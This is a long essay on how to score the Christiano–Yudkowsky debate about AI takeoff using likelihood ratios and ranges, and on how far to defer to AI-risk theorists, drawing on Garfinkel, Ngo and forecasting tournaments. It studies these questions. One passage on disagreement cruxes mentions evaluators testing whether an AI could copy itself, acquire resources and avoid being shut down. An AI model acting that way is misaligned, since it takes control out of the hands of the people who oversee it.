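Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky said in 2021 how likely he thought five years of smooth progress were. An observer who wants to learn from those years has to estimate both probabilities, and can usually defend only a range for each. Bayes' rule still works with ranges, and a workable method looks like this:

1. Take the claim from the original text and write down what would make it true.
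2. Estimate how probable each view made the event before reading what its defenders said afterwards.
3. Give each probability as a range that covers every reading a fair-minded person might defend.
4. Ask people who hold each view for their own side's numbers.
5. Count events with a common cause once.
6. Report how far the conclusion moves when the ranges change.

### A worked example

Suppose the claim that AI progress will be "smooth" means that between late 2021 and late 2026 the best systems will improve without any single jump worth five years of earlier progress. AlphaZero's lead in computer Go, which Christiano eventually put at about ten years, would have counted as such a jump, but the faster rise of Epoch AI's index since 2024 doesn't. If "smooth" instead meant that progress would continue at its old rate, METR's time horizons would have refuted the claim.

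As an illustration, suppose the gradualist view gave smooth progress a probability of 0.7 to 0.9. The discontinuity view's probability is harder to estimate. Someone who remembers that Yudkowsky wanted to bet on trends breaking might say 0.4, while one who recalls that he also expected business as usual until near the end might say 0.8.

The likelihood ratio is then between 0.875 (0.7/0.8) and 2.25 (0.9/0.4). An observer who started with even odds should now give the gradualist view a probability between 47% and 69%. The smooth years probably favour the gradualists a little, but a careful reader could follow every step and end up slightly more confident in Yudkowsky's view.

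| What the observer assumes | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|
| The full ranges | 0.875 to 2.25 | 47% to 69% |
| The gradualist probability is exactly 0.8 | 1 to 2 | 50% to 67% |
| The discontinuity probability is exactly 0.6 | 1.17 to 1.5 | 54% to 60% |
| A reader is equally generous to both sides | 1.125 to 1.75 | 53% to 64% |
| Three overlapping events are independent | 0.67 to 11.4 | 40% to 92% |

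Settling the discontinuity probability narrows the answer much more than settling the gradualist one, so an observer with limited time should spend it working out what Yudkowsky's view implied about these years.

The full ranges also slightly exaggerate the uncertainty, because each extreme combines a strict reading of one side with a generous reading of the other. A reader who was strict with both sides would assign 0.7 and 0.4, a ratio of 1.75, while a reader who was generous to both would assign 0.9 and 0.8, a ratio of 1.125.

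Adherents know their own view best, but once the result is known, they are tempted to say they expected it. An observer can discourage this by asking them at the same time how likely a jump is in the next five years. A supporter of the discontinuity view who says it gave the smooth years a probability of 0.8 leaves only 0.2 for a jump in those years. If she gives a jump in the next five years a much higher probability, she has to explain what has changed.

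### Three pieces of evidence or one?

People who think the record favours gradualists often cite Epoch AI's index, METR's time horizons and the predictable gains from larger models. If an observer assigns all three the likelihood ratio ranges above and multiplies them, the combined ratio lies between 0.67 and 11.4. Starting from even odds, the observer would then give gradualism a probability between 40% and 92%. The three measures largely describe the same models, so the top of that range probably overstates the evidence.

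The philosopher Howson (2017) notes in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that the logarithms of likelihood ratios add only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent. This means that if we assume a view is true, learning of one event must not change the probability of the next. The events here clearly don't meet that condition, so the observer should ask how probable each view made the second event given that the first had already happened.

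If Epoch AI's index has risen smoothly, both views should make a smooth rise in time horizons very likely, perhaps 0.95 for gradualists and 0.9 for their opponents, a ratio of only 1.06. If the first event has the middle values of 0.8 and 0.6, and the other two each have a ratio of 1.06, the combined ratio is about 1.49. That raises the probability of the gradualist view from 50% to 60%. The first event alone would have raised it to 57%, and three independent events with the same ratio as the first would have raised it to 70%.

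Often nobody knows how closely two events are related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives limits on the probability that both happen. If their probabilities are *p* and *q*, it is at least *p* + *q* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *p* and *q*.

If gradualists give each of two events a probability of 0.8, their probability for both lies between 0.6 and 0.8. If supporters of the discontinuity view give each event 0.6, their probability for both lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The combined likelihood ratio could therefore be anything from 1 to 4, while multiplying the two separate ratios gives 1.78. It reaches 4 only if supporters of the discontinuity view expected one measure or the other to jump, but never both together. That would be strange, since a much better model tends to raise most scores at once, so counting the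 events once is a sensible default.

Averaging several readers' numbers too early causes a related problem. Suppose two readers think that two events are independent. One gives each event a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. Their average for each event is 1/2, so if the events are independent, the probability of both happening should be 1/4. But the average of the readers' own probabilities for both happening is 5/18. The averages together imply a connection between the events that neither reader believes in. It's safer to calculate each reader's ratio for the whole set of events first and then compare the ratios.

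### Evidence that everyone already knows

The second step of the method is difficult because an observer in 2026 has to say how probable the events of the last five years were on each view, as if she didn't already know what happened.

Philosophers call a version of this the problem of old evidence. Glymour (1980) raised it in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* as an objection to Bayesian accounts of science. Bayes' rule multiplies a theory's probability by P(E | T)/P(E), where T is the theory and E the evidence. If a scientist is already certain of E, both probabilities are 1, and the theory's probability doesn't change. Yet in 1915 physicists were greatly impressed that general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century.

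The natural repair is to ask what the scientist would have believed if she hadn't known E, but Glymour doubted that this question usually has an answer. Le Verrier calculated the anomaly in Mercury's orbit in the mid-1800s, Newcomb recalculated it around 1890, and Doolittle confirmed it by a different method in 1912. Confidence in it grew over decades, so there is no obvious earlier set of beliefs to go back to.

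Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, distinguishes evidence learned after a theory was proposed from evidence known beforehand. The smooth years after 2021 are the first kind, and they are easier to use as evidence because both views were already in print for an observer to consult. AlphaGo, human evolution and the history of industry are harder to use because both men knew about them when they argued in 2021 and had partly formed their views to fit them.

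Howson ignores what anybody knows and asks what the theory itself implies. Astronomers had measured the unexplained part of Mercury's motion at 45 arc seconds a century, give or take 5. Einstein's theory gave 43, and the older theory made such a figure extremely improbable. The likelihood ratio was so large that physicists hardly needed to agree on how plausible Einstein's theory had been beforehand.

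This works less well for takeoff, because neither view implies a number for the years before AI takes over research. Howson accepts that the conclusion will often be indeterminate when the ratios are smaller, and thinks that forcing it to be precise is usually a mistake.

Sometimes people learn something new about old evidence. Glymour thought there was some truth in the idea that physicists in 1915 had learned of the connection between Einstein's theory and Mercury's orbit, even though the orbit was already known. Similarly, the calculation in which AI output triples every year showed how late world output could still look normal under Christiano's view. Anyone who had counted normal growth against Christiano should then have revised how likely such growth was under his view, even though nothing had happened in the economy.

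### A view is a family of models

"The discontinuity view" covers many specific models, and its supporters can move from one to another. A supporter in 2021 might have divided her confidence equally between two of them. Under the first, a jump could come in any year, and the probability of five smooth years was only 0.3. Under the second, no jump comes until AI does most of the research, and the probability was 0.9. Her overall probability of five smooth years was the average, 0.6.

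After five smooth years she should put 75% of her confidence in the second model and 25% in the first. This change is reasonable, but if somebody now asks how probable her view made the smooth years, she may well answer 0.9, the figure from the model she mostly believes. Compared with a gradualist's 0.8, that would make the smooth years slight evidence for her view. The correct comparison is 0.8 with her original 0.6, which favours the gradualist by 1.33 to 1.

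Her new confidence does affect the next test. If the two models' probabilities stay the same for another five years, she now gives smooth progress a probability of 0.75, and a second smooth period would favour the gradualist by only 1.07 to 1. But the second model can't keep making smooth progress likely forever, because it implies a jump once AI does most of the research.

To prevent swapping, an observer has to work out how much weight each model had at the start. Yudkowsky's 2008 writing allowed for the second model, so that model deserves some weight from long before 2021. A gradualist who expected the economy to change first might also swap, by retreating to the claim that only AI's abilities will improve smoothly.

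The extreme form of swapping is to build a model around the results. Howson imagines somebody tossing a fair-looking coin 100 times and then proposing that the observed number of heads was certain and that most of the moon is made of green cheese. If the coin landed heads 52 times, that result is almost 14 times as probable under this hypothesis as under the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Nobody should believe it, because it was absurd to begin with. A version of either view fitted to every event since 2021 will also have a high likelihood, so an observer has to ask how plausible it would have looked in 2021.

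A view that allows for many different futures should lose some credit to a narrower one whenever both fit what happened, even if its proponents argue honestly. *Rosenkrantz on severity and the problem of old evidence* quotes the philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz, who made a similar comparison between straight lines and more flexible curves. The straight lines have the higher average likelihood unless the curves fit the data sufficiently better.

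There may also be a third view. Glymour pointed out that a Bayesian can't leave out the possibility that all the theories under discussion are false. Suppose an observer starts with 40% on each of the two takeoff views and 20% on a third, that AI will improve slowly for many decades without any takeoff. If smooth progress has a probability of 0.95 under the third view, 0.8 under the gradualist view and 0.6 under the other takeoff view, then seeing it raises the gradualist view only to 43% and the third view to 25%. The 47% to 69% in the worked example assumes that one of the two takeoff views is true.

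### Evidence that makes an observer less certain

Some philosophers think a set of probabilities often represents a person's confidence better than a single probability does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee. Each member has precise opinions and updates on the evidence separately, and the person's confidence is the whole range of the members' answers. A set can distinguish someone who says 50% after watching a hundred coin tosses from someone who says 50% because she knows nothing about the coin.

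An observer who updates with a committee can become less precise whatever happens. In the worked example, smooth progress between 2021 and 2026 moved even odds to a range of 47% to 69%. A jump would have given a ratio between 0.1/0.6 and 0.3/0.2, and a range of 14% to 60%. Both ranges include the exact 50% she started with. This effect is called *dilation*, and the philosopher Roger White considers it a sign that something is wrong with the method. If she already knows that she will become less precise, it seems she should be less precise now.

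The individual members do update sensibly, however. The one who reads the two views as 0.9 and 0.4 goes to 69% after smooth progress and would have gone to 14% after a jump. The one who reads them as 0.7 and 0.8 goes to 47% and would have gone to 60%. Both learn from the evidence, but they disagree about which view it supports. More events of the same kind won't settle that disagreement, so somebody has to find out what the views meant.

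At the other extreme, an observer can be too open-minded to learn from evidence. If her range for the gradualist view starts at 0% to 100%, it will stay there after any ordinary evidence. Vallinder (*Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*) examines how widespread this problem is, while Bradley (2022, *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*) argues that a large class of imprecise beliefs avoids it. The practical solution is to start with a range that excludes values near 0% and 100%. With a likelihood ratio of 1.33, a starting range of 20% to 80% becomes 25% to 84%.

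### Is the exercise worth doing?

A sceptic could say that this arithmetic only disguises an opinion. Glymour thought that people can fit almost any inference into the Bayesian scheme by choosing suitable degrees of belief, and that "we learn nothing from this agreement". Jotto999 disagreed with Hanson on more points than with Yudkowsky, but would still have marked the result of Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate "ambiguous". The method above doesn't supply weights for the points each man won, and Kokotajlo, who thought Yudkowsky had done better, conceded that the verdict depended on those weights.

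Forensic scientists have had a similar argument about whether experts should give courts a likelihood ratio. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, Lund and Iyer (2016) argued that no single number can be an objective or definitive measure of the evidence. They reanalysed a published glass case and showed that the conclusion varied with the assumptions, even among assumptions that fitted the available data. The paper's later version adds that Bayesian decision theory applies to a person's own decisions and doesn't justify handing an expert's ratio to somebody else. For the same reason, an observer of the takeoff debate can ask adherents for their numbers but shouldn't simply adopt them.

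Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, replied that everyone already agreed experts shouldn't impose their ratios on others. They thought an expert should express even a purely subjective opinion as a likelihood ratio and explain its basis.

Other critics object to giving a range for the likelihood ratio. *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty* (Taroni, Bozza and colleagues, 2016) rejects the idea that a likelihood ratio has a true value which experts can estimate with a margin of error. *How can courts take into account the uncertainty in a likelihood ratio?* argues that the ratio already includes the uncertainty, and recommends testing how sensitive it is to the assumptions. The takeoff example can accommodate both objections because the figures 0.875 and 2.25 come from different readings of the same texts. They show how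 sensitive the ratio is to the choice of reading, rather than a margin of error around a true ratio.

Ranges also help with a disagreement in the comments on Jotto999's essay. Jotto999 argued that an uncertain forecaster should publish a wider distribution, and that withholding it only obscures what he thinks. The commenter adamShimi, defending Yudkowsky's refusal to give dates, replied that some distributions are too hard to calculate. He wrote that giving a precise forecast anyway would be like picking one solution of an equation that has many and calling it "the" solution. A range lets a forecaster publish an estimate while admitting that several answers are possible.

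The sceptics are right that informal scoring can't show which side is ahead when the range of likelihood ratios includes 1. But someone who refuses to score, and keeps exactly the same confidence after five years of evidence, is behaving as if the ratio were exactly 1, and nothing in the texts supports choosing that value.

The exercise is most useful for testing overstated claims. To go from even odds to 90%, an observer needs a likelihood ratio of 9, which is four times the top of the range in the worked example. Anyone who says that the smooth years have vindicated the gradualists therefore has to explain why the discontinuity view gave those years a probability of no more than about 0.1. As Christiano wrote in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, worldviews don't usually "get falsified so much as modestly undermined".

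### The view and its advocate

When Christiano planned his response to an Olympiad gold, he listed his probability of a hard takeoff separately from Yudkowsky's credit as a forecaster. An observer should also keep them separate, because an event can affect the two differently.

Christiano's forecast of income from Codex, a coding assistant, was far too low, which counts against him as a forecaster of AI revenue. The evidence on the gradualist view is mixed. The view implies that AI will earn a lot of money while it is still well below human level, and coding assistants have done that. But their income also grew more abruptly than he expected, which counts somewhat against the view.

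An observer can easily count the miss twice. She might trust Christiano less because of Codex, and then trust gradualism less because its main advocate now seems less reliable. If she has already considered what the income implies about gradualism, the second update should be small, and is justified only to the extent that she relied on Christiano's judgement for things she couldn't check herself. One reply under the Olympiad post argued similarly for updating less than the bet implied, because people's other evidence about the two men wasn't independent of it.

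## How much should one defer to theorists whose records cannot be scored?

Most people who want an opinion about takeoff can't check the technical arguments, so they partly defer to somebody who can. To *defer* is to move one's own probability toward another person's because of who that person is. Deferring is risky here because neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano has a long list of scored forecasts. Yudkowsky also did more than almost anyone to start the field, and he holds one of its most extreme views.

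In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay, often known as "Death with Dignity", in which he wrote as if extinction by AI were nearly certain. Ben Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, thought it had a large effect on people even though it contained few new arguments. Two months later, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he argued that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on AI risk.

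Garfinkel did not tell people to ignore Yudkowsky or stop worrying. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, which he considered extremely high, and he did not claim that his own forecasting record was better. But he thought too much confidence in doom would lead people to neglect other risks, make them miserable and damage the field's reputation.

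### The examples

Two of Garfinkel's examples are old predictions that were clearly wrong. In an essay he last revised in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology able to build things atom by atom would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought people were virtually certain to misuse it and wanted superintelligence to arrive first. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. One commenter pointed out that the original passage calls this only a guess.

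Garfinkel's other examples are disputed. He thought Yudkowsky made an extreme forecast for weak reasons in the 2008 debate. One reason was that a person's genome fits in less than a gigabyte, which suggests that the design of a mind can be compact. Garfinkel replied that an AI with short code might still need enormous computing power, so the genome's small size doesn't mean that a small team with ordinary computers could build one.

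Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky, who put the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, was far more confident than his arguments justified, since they mostly assumed a very fast takeoff. Another of Garfinkel's examples was *coherence arguments*, which start from a theorem that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising some quantity. He thought critics had shown that this implies little about how real AI systems will behave. After reading the comments, he said he might remove that example.

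Finally, Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account. A defender answered that Yudkowsky had disowned his earliest views many times and still believed the disputed ones, so he could hardly call them mistakes. That reply is fair, because a critic who wants to count the disputed examples as misses first has to show that Yudkowsky was wrong about them.

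### How much can a selected list show?

Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" in his heading and said a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He later explained in the comments that he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists some years earlier to learn the history of the field, and had come away with the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage. When he decided to write the essay, he used the examples that came to mind first. He then realised that he couldn't defend the claim about every stage, and dropped it instead of doing a thorough count.

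He was admirably open about this, but it limits what readers can conclude from the list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good forecaster gets 20 of 100 bold predictions wrong and a bad one gets 50 wrong. A critic looking for six misses will find them in either case, so they can't help a reader decide which kind of forecaster this is. One commenter made the same point by claiming he could write a more damning essay about any other central figure in effective altruism, the movement most of the readers belonged to.

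A selected list can still be informative if its worst items are unusually bad. Garfinkel used this argument to defend the nanotechnology example. Most people have held silly opinions at 20, he argued, but few have concluded that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then devoted their careers to preventing it. He also thought the belief was strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's present one about AI.

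Critics also objected that the title of Garfinkel's essay suggested a balanced assessment of how much to defer to Yudkowsky, while the essay listed only negative evidence. A commenter who works at MIRI worried that singling out someone unusually candid would discourage others from sharing their strange ideas. Garfinkel conceded that his evidence hadn't established his main claim, because he had never weighed the bad examples against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insights. He said he should have either defended the claim properly or presented the essay as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability.

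### Do predictions from 1999 still count?

One defender compared the nanotechnology example to digging up an old school essay. He listed some of his own early beliefs, including that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode within a year. Garfinkel answered that old predictions are the ones that can now be tested. Nobody can yet say whether a 2022 forecast about superintelligence was right.

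Commenters also disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's later disavowal should count in his favor. One said that disowning an opinion doesn't erase a bad prediction from someone's record. Another thought that someone who visibly learns from a mistake is less likely to repeat it. Yudkowsky did write a long series of essays about his early errors, but as Garfinkel remembered them, they mostly explained why he had taken so long to worry about AI. They're better evidence that he changed his mind about the danger than that he became more cautious about predicting dates.

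A stranger defence was that humanity's survival shouldn't count against a forecast of extinction, since no one would be left to observe an extinction. Another commenter objected with a story about two captives in a room with a device. One of them, Eli, is 99% sure it is a bomb with an even chance of exploding each minute. Twelve hours later they're still alive, and Eli says he's pretty sure there is a bomb in the light fixture too.

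The other captive should trust Eli less. Even after 12 minutes, they would have had only a 1 in 4,096 chance of surviving such a bomb, so their survival would already have cut the probability that Eli was right from 99% to about 2%. The first commenter wrote "oops", though he still found it odd that Eli could never have collected on a bet that the bomb would explode. If survival didn't count against Eli, people who predict extinction could never lose credit for being wrong.

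### Originality and reliability

Richard Ngo, who took part in the 2021 dialogues, argued that Yudkowsky should not lose his special standing because of a mixed record. He wrote in the comments that forecasting in a new field is very different from forecasting the weather, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". In his view, most people with cleaner records have them because they never made big claims. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but still thought people should defer more to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views than to almost anyone else's.

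Garfinkel replied that Ngo had merged two questions: whether Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker, and whether people should give unusual weight to his probabilities. Garfinkel readily said yes to the first. To illustrate the difference, he gave the example of somebody who says in 2020 that there is a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. Russia then invades Ukraine, and other people raise their estimates, though not nearly to 50%. The early warning may have contained a valuable insight, but it doesn't follow that the person who gave it was better calibrated than the people who raised their estimates. The five years passed without a nuclear war, so that person would have scored about one bit worse than somebody who had said 2%.

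Being early can even be a reason to doubt a theorist. Pioneers have usually thought about their subject longer than anyone else, but they may also be attached to their theory, or may have reached it first because they needed less evidence than others. Someone who starts as a sceptic and later changes his mind, as Karnofsky did about AI risk, has at least shown that he can be persuaded.

Ngo doubted that the probabilities matter much, since deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed. Work to prevent a pandemic from wiping out humanity is useful only if AI doesn't do so first. A 50% chance of doom from AI therefore halves the value of that work, a 95% chance divides it by 20, and a 99.99% chance divides it by 10,000. Shah had heard the last figure attributed to Yudkowsky, while Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's considered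 view was about 95%. The pandemic work is worth 500 times more at 95% than at 99.99%, so a person who wanted to adopt Yudkowsky's probability would first have to find out what it was.

Ngo considered an organisation that is valuable only if Yudkowsky's key claims are right. Suppose Yudkowsky gives those claims a 90% probability and everyone else gives them 10%. Someone who halves Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, and then gives him 30% of the weight, gets 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 20%. Giving Yudkowsky this much weight doubles the organisation's expected value, which Ngo considered a small change given the other uncertainties. Shah thought giving somebody's priorities 20% of a budget instead of 10% was a big change.

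Ngo's point is persuasive for researchers choosing what to read, because they need good ideas more than exact odds. Garfinkel's distinction matters more to people dividing a budget or trying to work out how worried to be.

### Following advice instead of probabilities

A month later, Ngo (2022) turned his objection into a general proposal in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*. The usual approach is to estimate how accurate each person has been, average their probabilities weighted by that accuracy, and act on the result. Ngo thought this mixes their beliefs too early.

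He gave the example of a student deciding whether to apply to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One adviser thinks she will probably get in but would regret going, while another thinks she would love it but has almost no chance of getting in. If we invent numbers for this, the first might give her a 90% chance of admission and a 10% chance of being happy there if she goes, and the second 10% and 90%. Each adviser then gives her a 9% chance of getting in and being happy there. But if she averages their answers to each question and multiplies the two averages of 50%, she gets 25%, which is far higher than either adviser's estimate.

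Ngo would instead have each adviser recommend a complete plan, and both would tell her not to put much effort into applying. In general, a person following his method would:

1. estimate how useful each worldview's advice has been;
2. find out which decisions each worldview cares about most;
3. combine the advice into one plan, for example by giving each worldview a share of the budget.

An overconfident adviser may still rank the options correctly. An adviser who always says "don't believe extreme claims" will usually be right, but may lead a decision-maker to miss the one opportunity that mattered. Ngo would therefore give more credit for predictions that were new and pointed in the right direction than for precise calibration.

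He acknowledged that plans can conflict outright, and that it's harder to learn how good advice was than whether a prediction came true, since people follow only some of the advice they get. He also asked whether he had replaced a hard problem with a harder one about how imaginary delegates should bargain. But he thought people at least find compromise between plans intuitive.

Yudkowsky's past advice is also difficult to judge. He urged people to study AI safety long before most researchers took it seriously, which Ngo regarded as robustly good. Shah thought the overall effect was probably positive but pointed to machine-learning researchers who had dismissed the subject because they found Yudkowsky off-putting. Ngo's method helps people act despite disagreement, but it doesn't produce a probability that takeoff will be sudden.

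### Does short-run accuracy identify the right long-run view?

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 to test whether the people who forecast the next few years best also had the most reliable views about the rest of the century. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's reasoning. The organisers rewarded them for persuading others as well as for being accurate.

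AI experts and superforecasters didn't converge in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Institute scored them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

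| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results largely reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. Counted as one event, they favor the experts by a likelihood ratio of only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If they were independent, the ratio would be roughly 65 to 1, or about six bits in the experts' favor.

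The experts expected too much progress in climate technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the experts' median forecast had been $3.50 and the superforecasters' $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. So the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only in AI. They may have understood AI better, or they may just tend to expect a lot from the technology they study.

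Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but as individuals they didn't beat simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. Yudkowsky had told Christiano in 2021 that any superforecaster could extend a line on a graph, and on these questions the superforecasters were no more accurate than that method.

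The Institute then compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the others.

Accuracy may still be relevant to long-term judgement. With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to stand out from chance, and 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. If only 30% of the variation in accuracy scores reflected real skill, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as about 0.11, too small to detect. But this tournament doesn't support the claim that the best forecasters have shown AI risk to be low, or the claim that they have shown it to be high.

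More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Naming a judge is a sensible way to handle a vague term, but it makes the result depend on one philosopher's opinion.

### When each side tried to find out why

The Institute next had people who disagreed about AI risk examine their disagreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people from two camps. The concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds about the danger.

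Neither group changed its views much. One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers estimated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of roughly twenty. Rosenberg and colleagues published a journal version in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

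Christiano and Yudkowsky failed to find a decisive near-term bet in their tiring 2021 dialogues. These participants were explicitly told to look for one and had researchers to organise the search, but they did little better. This suggests that tiredness and poor organisation weren't the main reasons the 2021 dialogues produced so few bets.

The camps were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) called this one of the study's most thought-provoking results. The question covered big falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 0.12%. Still, the sceptics didn't dismiss the danger altogether, and much of the dispute seems to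 be about how soon it will come.

### Four ways to defer

An outsider could defer to one theorist, average the views of informed people, follow a forecasting crowd, or ignore reputations and judge only the arguments. The Olympiad gold is one of the few events for which most of these policies produced a probability in advance. The penalty below is the absolute value of the logarithmic score from the bet, so lower is better.

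| Policy | Probability of a gold by 2025 | Penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 |
| Defer to Christiano | 8% | 3.6 |
| Average the two | 12% | 3.1 |
| Follow the tournament's experts | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Follow the superforecasters | 2.3% | 5.4 |
| Judge the arguments alone | Depends on the reader | Unknown |

This is a single event, the terms differed slightly between forecasters, and it has more to do with the speed of progress than with its smoothness. But it does show that the group with the best general credentials can do worst on a specific subject. The superforecasters also made their forecasts several months after the two men, with a little more information.

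One advantage of deferring to a single theorist is that his beliefs at least fit together. But an outsider has to choose the theorist, and may choose the one whose conclusion she already likes. Even if Yudkowsky were the best individual thinker on AI risk, as some of Garfinkel's critics believed, she would need a reason to think he is more accurate than the average of the other experts before deferring to him alone. Taking medians improved accuracy in the tournament, which suggests that the average is hard to beat, at least on short-run questions.

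Garfinkel preferred averaging, though he called it "far-from-optimal". Most people who work on AI risk chose the job because they already thought the risk was high, so their average estimate may be too high. They also influence one another. A commenter proposed Nate Soares, who largely agrees with Yudkowsky, as a second expert witness for the same view. Another replied that Soares could hardly have become head of MIRI if he disagreed with Yudkowsky.

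The method of averaging also changes the answer by a factor of about six, even if both camps get equal weight. The midpoint between their estimates of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while averaging the logarithms of their odds, which many forecasters prefer, gives 1.7%.

Readers who can judge the arguments alone avoid these problems. Several commenters thought judging only the arguments was the only respectable policy, and disliked seeing anyone examine a thinker's credibility instead of his reasoning. But reputations influence which arguments people hear. One commenter admitted that he would probably have skipped Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect disaster if a stranger had written it.

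As a reasonable compromise, a newcomer can let pioneers suggest which possibilities to consider and take her starting probability from a broad group of informed people. She should give agreement among close colleagues much less weight than agreement among people who formed their views independently, and depart from the group's view where she understands an argument well enough to see that it fails.

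### The same test for Christiano and the crowd

A hostile writer could compile a similar list about Christiano, including his first reaction to the Olympiad question, his forecast of Codex's revenue and his surprise at the gains from transformers. It would be as selective as Garfinkel's list and would show as little about how often Christiano is right.

Yudkowsky's clear errors were predicting dramatic events too early, while Christiano's were mostly underestimating how fast AI would improve or make money. A reader who defers to Christiano should expect things to happen somewhat sooner than he says, and one who defers to Yudkowsky should be less confident than he is. Even with these corrections, the reader can't tell whether takeoff will be sudden.

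Christiano's moderate tone shouldn't earn him much extra trust. Ngo pointed out that some people report what their own model implies, while others first adjust for the opinions of people who disagree. The second group will sound better calibrated even if their own models are worse, and if everybody adjusts toward everybody else, they may all repeat opinions that nobody has checked. Christiano earns more trust by having offered bets and written down in advance what he would conclude if he lost.

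Only the superforecasters have a record here that nobody selected after the fact, since the organisers wrote all the questions before anyone knew the answers. That record is a good reason to trust them about the price of hydrogen next year, but a much weaker reason to accept their 0.38% estimate for extinction by AI, because they were furthest off on AI and the tournament showed no link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk.
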